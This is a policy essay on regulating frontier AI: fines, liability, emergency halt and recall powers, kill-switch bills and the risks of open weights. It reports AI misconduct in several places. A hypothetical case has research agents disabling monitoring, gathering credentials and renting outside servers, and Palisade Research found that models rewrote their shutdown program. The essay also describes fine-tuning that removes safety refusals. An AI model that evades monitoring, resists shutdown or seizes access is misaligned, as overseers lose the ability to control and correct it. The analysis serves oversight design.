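Some specialist insurers sell AI cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering losses from chatbots that perform worse than expected. These policies mostly suit businesses that want cover against wrong answers from a customer service bot, because the bot's past error rate helps the insurer set a price.

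Insurance cover for frontier developers appears to be much smaller than their possible liabilities. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one source put the figure well below that. Even $300 million is less than a third of the $1 billion in damage that the American state laws treat as a catastrophe. A law that required full insurance immediately might therefore amount to a ban. Starting the required amount near what the market can supply and raising it each year would avoid this but protect the public less at first.

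### How large the fines are

California, New York and the EU can fine developers whether or not anyone has been hurt. The EU figures here are for general-purpose models.

| Law | Maximum fine | Share of $500 million revenue | Share of $20 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| RAISE Act, as amended | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 0.2%, then 0.6% | 0.005%, then 0.015% |
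| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | About 3% | 3% |

A $1 million fine equals 26 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, and 0.1% of the cost of a $1 billion training run. If following its own safety framework would delay a model by a day, the company could lose far more by complying than by paying the fine. The EU's maximum fine, $600 million for the same company, is large enough to affect a decision about a release.

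Legislators deliberately set the American fines low. An early draft of SB 53 had a maximum of $10 million, and New York's original bill allowed up to $30 million for repeat offences, according to San Francisco Public Press. The newspaper calculates that $1 million for an event that kills 50 people is $20,000 a life. That comparison is a little unfair, because the fine punishes a breach of the law's duties and the families could still sue for the deaths. A $1 million fine is a weak deterrent on its own, although several breaches could bring several fines, and a public finding that a company had lied about safety might cost it more in lost customers.

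Enforcement has barely begun. New York can't fine anyone until its law takes effect in January, and the EU gained the power to impose fines only in August. In California, only the Attorney General can sue under SB 53. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking that law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework called for. OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguously worded and didn't require the safeguards for that model. A company can more easily find such ambiguities when it wrote the commitments itself, so vague frameworks make both fines and audits less effective.

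Regulators have imposed some penalties under older laws. In 2025 Italy's privacy regulator fined the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million for data protection violations, including failing to keep children out.

### Whether liability could replace rules made in advance

Supporters of liability argue that it can adapt without new legislation. A legislature in 2023 could hardly have written good rules for companion chatbots, but a negligence claim can address a danger that nobody foresaw when the law was made. Liability also costs nothing when no harm occurs, and it leaves developers free to find cheaper safeguards. Rogers's study of medical devices suggests that fear of lawsuits can also partly substitute for a regulator.

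*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) explains when liability works better than safety rules. Liability has the advantage when companies know more about their risks than officials do. It also has the advantage that courts act only after harm has occurred. Rules work better when companies couldn't pay for the harm or would probably escape being sued.

Some features of frontier AI favour liability and others favour regulation. Developers know their models best, which favours liability, although even they understand rare dangers poorly. Liability works well when a chatbot harms an identifiable user, because there is a transcript, a known company and often enough money to pay compensation. Requiring a licence for every chatbot would be an expensive way to prevent such harms. Liability works less well if someone uses a model to help design a pathogen. Investigators might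 never learn which model was used, and the damage could exceed the value of any developer. The threat of a lawsuit would then have little effect on the developer's decisions, and compensation could not reverse the deaths.

Small, scattered harms can escape liability as well. If a model's bad financial advice costs a million people $50 each, no one will sue alone over $50, even though the total is $50 million. Class actions help if the victims can be found and their cases are similar. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) suggests a compensation fund that pays people injured by AI without requiring them to prove fault. The fund would help victims who can't work out who was responsible, but it would cover only injuries and deaths. It would make developers more careful only if riskier ones paid more into it.

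Rules and liability can also strengthen each other. If SB 53 makes a developer publish a safety framework, a family's lawyer can compare what the company promised with what it did, and an incident report can show when the company first knew of a danger. This is a reason to reject laws that make compliance a complete defence. ARI would not even let compliance create a presumption against liability. But a careful company could then follow every rule and still lose a jury trial to a sympathetic claimant. Letting the company use its compliance as evidence of care, as it could use a thorough audit, would address much of that concern.

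## Powers to halt or recall a model, and where they fail

Fines and lawsuits work too slowly to be of much use while a model is doing damage. In an emergency, a government needs the power to order the developer to stop. The EU has been able to enforce such a power over general-purpose models since August 2026. US officials used export controls in June to take two Anthropic models out of service, but neither Congress nor the UK Parliament has passed a law designed for this.

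### What a stop order must specify

The law must define what event or finding allows officials to order a model halted or recalled. Harm that has already happened, such as ten deaths, is easy to verify, but acting on it is too late for the victims. Officials can act earlier on a warning sign, such as a model escaping from a test, though this causes more false alarms. The law must also set how strong the evidence has to be. American law often requires "substantial evidence", which means enough for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion, even if another reasonable person would not.

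A minister can order a halt or recall within hours and answers to voters, but may want to punish one company or protect another. A judge is more independent but slower. A law can combine the two by letting an official act first and requiring a judge to review the order soon afterwards.

An order to halt a model could stop training, internal use, release, or a public service already in use, and the costs differ greatly. Suppose a developer pays $2 an hour for each of 100,000 chips. Pausing a training run for 72 hours wastes about $14 million, and the developer can resume from its last saved copy. If the same company earns $20 billion a year, shutting down all its products for 72 hours costs it about $164 million, and its customers lose money too. A law that lets officials stop only the public service leaves them with the most expensive option.

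The law also needs to limit how long an emergency measure can last and allow appeals against it. Otherwise, an official could turn the measure into a permanent ban and never have to justify it.

### A hypothetical case under ARI's emergency order

ARI's proposal would let senior officials in named federal offices halt a model's development, internal use or release when existing standards are not enough to address a danger. The officials could also order a specific fix or recall the model from service.

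Suppose government examiners find one morning that a developer's research agents have been switching off monitoring software and collecting passwords to an outside cloud service. The examiners must report an imminent danger immediately. The developer says it has changed the passwords and the problem is over. That afternoon, after taking technical advice, an official orders the developer to stop using the model internally, effective immediately. The public product runs on an older model, so the order doesn't disrupt service to customers.

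The order lapses at 3 p.m. on Thursday unless the government asks a court to extend it. Investigators spend Tuesday and Wednesday reading logs. If they find the agents were part of a planned test, the government can let the order lapse, and the developer has lost three days of research. If they find the agents had already rented servers elsewhere, the government goes to court on Thursday morning, and the order stays in force while a judge considers the request.

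The judge must decide whether there is substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The logs are clear evidence that the developer lost control, but the government must also explain what severe harm was about to follow, which is harder. If the judge upholds the order, the developer can appeal. The order lapses if the judge doesn't rule within a fixed period, whose length ARI does not specify.

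This design lets officials act quickly but makes it hard for them to keep a company shut down without evidence. A statute would also need to stop them from issuing a new order on the same facts each time one lapsed. The "imminent" test makes the power unsuitable for slower dangers, such as a half-trained model that might become dangerous in six months. ARI would deal with most of those through the stopping conditions in each developer's safety framework.

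### How the other powers compare

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | What can stop | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission considers it necessary and appropriate | European Commission | Supply of the model in the EU | In force; enforceable since August 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Secretary of Homeland Security | The model, which officials can slow or shut down | House bill, introduced 23 July 2026 |
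| Senate draft | The government judges the model unsafe | Undecided | Release | Under negotiation in September 2026 |
| California's recommendation | A company refuses to contain a dangerous system | State officials | The system | Recommendation, November 2026 |
| ARI's order | Present or imminent severe harm | Senior federal officials, then a court | Training, internal use, release or service | Proposal |

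Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a company that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. The Commission's AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, and the Commission can make any resulting promises legally binding. A company can challenge a decision in the EU's General Court, but the decision normally stays in force in the meantime. This procedure suits a problem that develops over months, but it has no emergency timetable. Because the Act is mostly about models on the European market, it also gives the Commission little power over training or purely internal use.

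The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security would consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence before using the power, but neither could veto its use.

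TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* lists the bill's two triggers. The first probably comes too late, since officials could act on it only after ten people had died or the damage had reached $100 million. The second, loss of control, is probably too broad. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that the bill defines it as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. Read literally, that includes a coding agent that deletes a customer's files. Much would depend on the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which would later write rules on which companies, models and incidents the law covers. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) similarly argues in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that kill switch proposals in general leave it dangerously unclear who would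 use the switches, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

The penalties are large by American standards. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) lists fines of up to $2 million a day for having no kill switch and up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so it could in theory defy an order and still keep almost two-thirds of its revenue. After 30 days, the fines would equal the EU's maximum for a company of that size.

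By late November, Lieu had become chair of the House Democratic caucus and wanted Congress to pass shutdown powers before its new members took their seats in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would let the government block the release of certain models and require developers to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill, based on Reuters' account. Companies could challenge the government's decision in federal court. The negotiators had not published the text and were still arguing about how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests. A power that covers only release would do nothing about agents that escape from a developer's own computers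 or dangers discovered after launch.

California's recommendation is the most cautious. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state would step in only when a company refused to contain its system. Waiting for a refusal is sensible in most cases, since a developer can usually shut down its own model faster than an official can. But officials must know about the danger before they can ask the company to act, and California's reporting law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack.

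The UK's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants the state to be able to restrict or halt the deployment of a model. It also wants to give developers a legal duty to prevent harm and to make it a crime to misuse a model to cause harm. A British regulator with these powers could block a service for British customers, but it couldn't stop a training run in California.

### Switching off a model that people depend on

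A provider can withdraw a hosted model quickly, but doing so abruptly cuts off the people and organisations that depend on it. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, forcing airlines to cancel flights and hospitals to postpone appointments. If hospitals and banks come to rely as heavily on one AI model, a sudden recall could do similar damage. Officials who know this may hesitate to order a recall even when they should.

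Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also cause harm. If an agent stops after paying half of a company's suppliers, its replacement may pay some of them twice. An order may also affect more people than officials intended, as it did in June, when Anthropic had to cut off all its users, not just foreign nationals. Regulators should therefore find out in advance which partial measures each developer can carry out, such as cutting agents off from the internet while still letting people ask the model questions.

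Recalling a model requires a fallback. Developers can keep an older model ready to take over, and essential services can practise switching to another supplier or to manual work. EU financial rules already require banks to have exit plans for outside technology that supports their critical functions. A fallback fails if it has the same flaw as the model it replaces. This is quite likely when both come from one developer, so a second supplier gives better protection, though it costs more.

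The off switch itself needs protection, both from attackers and from the model. An attacker who took control of it could disable the model in every hospital that used it. In 2025, Palisade Research found that some models rewrote a program meant to shut them down, in some cases after being told to allow the shutdown. They could do this because the program was on a computer they controlled. Developers should put the switch in a system that the model has no permission to change, such as the software that assigns work to the servers.

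Even a well-protected shutdown switch works only on servers that the developer controls. If a thief copies the weights, or the model copies itself elsewhere, officials need to find the new servers and persuade or order their owner to shut the model down.

### Weights that nobody can recall

A government could order websites to take down a model's published weights, but it couldn't find and delete the copies on private computers.

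Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. A year earlier, it had estimated the gap at about a year. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models were still some months behind. If the gap is three months, halting the best closed model keeps its abilities from the public for about three months, until people can download a similar open-weight model. The gap for a particular ability, such as planning a laboratory experiment, may be much longer or shorter than the average.

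Because users can retrain an open-weight model, testing only the version the developer intends to publish is not enough. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, removed nearly all the refusals from one of Meta's open-weight models on a budget of less than $200. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers deliberately trained the larger one to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its High threshold in both fields, which helped persuade OpenAI to publish.

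A developer can also try to keep a model from learning a dangerous ability. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. That was still well above the previous model's 33%.

| Model | Score on the hacking test |
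|---|---|
| Previous Kimi model | 33% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the cyberattack material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |

Moonshot deserves some credit for giving up part of an ability that many customers would pay for. But the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. And because an attacker can try a task more than once, the difference between 90.5% and 81% probably matters less than it seems.

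Moonshot released the model on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. During those 12 days a government could still have asked the company to wait. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) notes that by 3 December the model led all open-weight models on an independent index. Many people have therefore probably downloaded it.

Whether such a removal lasts depends on the subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered information related to biological weapons out of the training data of fairly small models. The models still lacked this knowledge after 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the missing material, and the filtering had little effect on their performance in unrelated subjects. This is far better than a refusal that someone can remove for $200. However, the models could still use dangerous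 information that a user included in a prompt, so an attacker with the right documents could get around the filter.

Hacking ability is harder to remove because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. A model that can find and repair a flaw in a program has most of the skill needed to exploit it, which probably explains why Kimi K3.1 Pro still scored 81%. Anyone could also retrain the model on public hacking exercises, many of which have published solutions, to restore the missing ability.

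The AI Kill Switch Act would in effect ban the companies it covers from releasing open-weight models unless CISA made an exception, because a company can't publish a model's weights and keep the ability to shut it down. The bill's sponsors may not have intended this. But Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports that the bill covers companies earning at least $500 million a year from a powerful model, so a company that gave away an equally powerful model and earned little from it would be exempt.

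### Developers in other countries

Outside the US and China, governments mostly have to regulate AI companies based abroad, and one way to do this is to control access to their own markets. In March 2019, China and the EU grounded Boeing's 737 MAX before the US did, and Boeing couldn't avoid the bans because aircraft need airports. Governments have similar power over hosted AI services, since a foreign company that wants paying customers has to obey local law. But blocking a service doesn't stop people from running a model whose weights are open. In January 2025, Italy's privacy regulator ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but Italians could still download the weights of its R1 model and run them.

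Controls on chips and cloud computing act earlier, by making powerful models harder to train. For years, Chinese companies avoided American limits on chip exports by renting the chips in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Moonshot would expect the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

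A longer gap would make a halt in the US or Europe more useful, because an open-weight equivalent would take longer to appear. But these controls don't distinguish safe models from dangerous ones, and only the few countries that dominate the chip supply chain can impose them. They also do little about models already public, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. And they give China a reason to build its own chips, which would make the controls much less effective.

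An international agreement could cover what national laws miss. The British government, which opposes making tests compulsory through national law alone, has put its hopes in the G20. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out Andy Burnham's plan for a "Manchester Compact" under Britain's presidency of the group in 2027. It has four guardrails:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
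- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks;
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

AISI will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham told MPs that independent experts might work inside the AI companies (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He also quoted a letter in which AISI said that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though AISI was highly uncertain about this.

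The G20 is a reasonable choice because the US, China and the EU are all members, but it works by consensus and its declarations aren't binding. The first guardrail implies a power to stop a model but doesn't specify who would hold it. The fourth is hard to reconcile with open release, since a developer that publishes weights can't keep them from bad actors. China is also unlikely to accept a limit on its most successful way of competing with American companies. The summit is not until November 2027, and Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, doubts that Burnham's timetable will hold. If open-weight models stay only a few months behind closed ones, the public will be able to download models that match today's best closed ones well before the leaders meet.

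It might be easier to reach a narrower agreement, in which governments promise to warn one another when a model escapes its developer's control and to help shut down copies on servers in their own countries. China has as much reason as the US to want that help.

### The case for open release

Open-weight models put pressure on the prices of closed models and let small companies and poorer countries build on work they couldn't afford to do themselves. A hospital can run one on its own computers to keep patients' records private, and researchers can study its internal workings without its developer's permission. In evidence to a House of Lords committee, published by UK Parliament, Moez Draief argued that openness lets many people examine and test the technology. Baroness Fraser of Craigmaddie suggested that closed models would be much easier to regulate. Both points are sound, which makes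 it difficult to choose between open and closed models.

Some users benefit from the fact that open-weight models can't be recalled. A company that builds its product on one doesn't have to worry that the developer will withdraw it or that the US government will order a halt. For a country that distrusts both American and Chinese officials, this may matter more than having the best model.

Supporters of open release also ask how much risk each new model adds. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers should compare an open model with what people could already do using closed models, search engines and other tools. By this test, one more open model of ordinary ability adds almost no danger. The test is a good one, but it supports a stricter rule for the first open model that can do something seriously harmful, because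 once that model is released, later ones with the same ability will seem to add little risk. A government could require approval only for an open release that would clearly exceed all existing open models in a listed dangerous ability.

### Strengthening defences instead

If dangerous abilities will spread whatever governments do, preparing for them may be better. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that as AI gets cheaper to develop, restricting it becomes less feasible, so societies also need to avoid, resist and recover from harmful uses. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), calls the time between an ability's first appearance and its general spread an "adaptation buffer". On this view, a halt is useful mainly because it gives defenders more time.

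The British government set aside £500 million in its latest budget for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. A bill before Parliament would require essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. Burnham told MPs that organisations reported more AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Barker reports that after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, the AI minister advised people to open a second bank account.

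Defences take time to put in place, however. In March 2017 Microsoft published a fix for a flaw in Windows. Many organisations still had not installed it two months later, when the WannaCry attack used the flaw to disrupt about a third of NHS trusts in England. A three-month buffer would have given a well-run bank enough time to install the fix, but would have been too short for many of those hospitals.

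Defences also work better against some dangers than others. Repairing a flaw in a program stops every attack that relied on it. There is no equivalent repair for the human body against a new pathogen, and even a very fast vaccine takes months to reach most people. But filtering seems to work better for biology than for hacking. Governments therefore have the strongest reason to require filtering and pre-release approval for open-weight models that could help make biological weapons. For hacking, more of the money should go into repairing software before models as capable as today's best closed ones are free to download.
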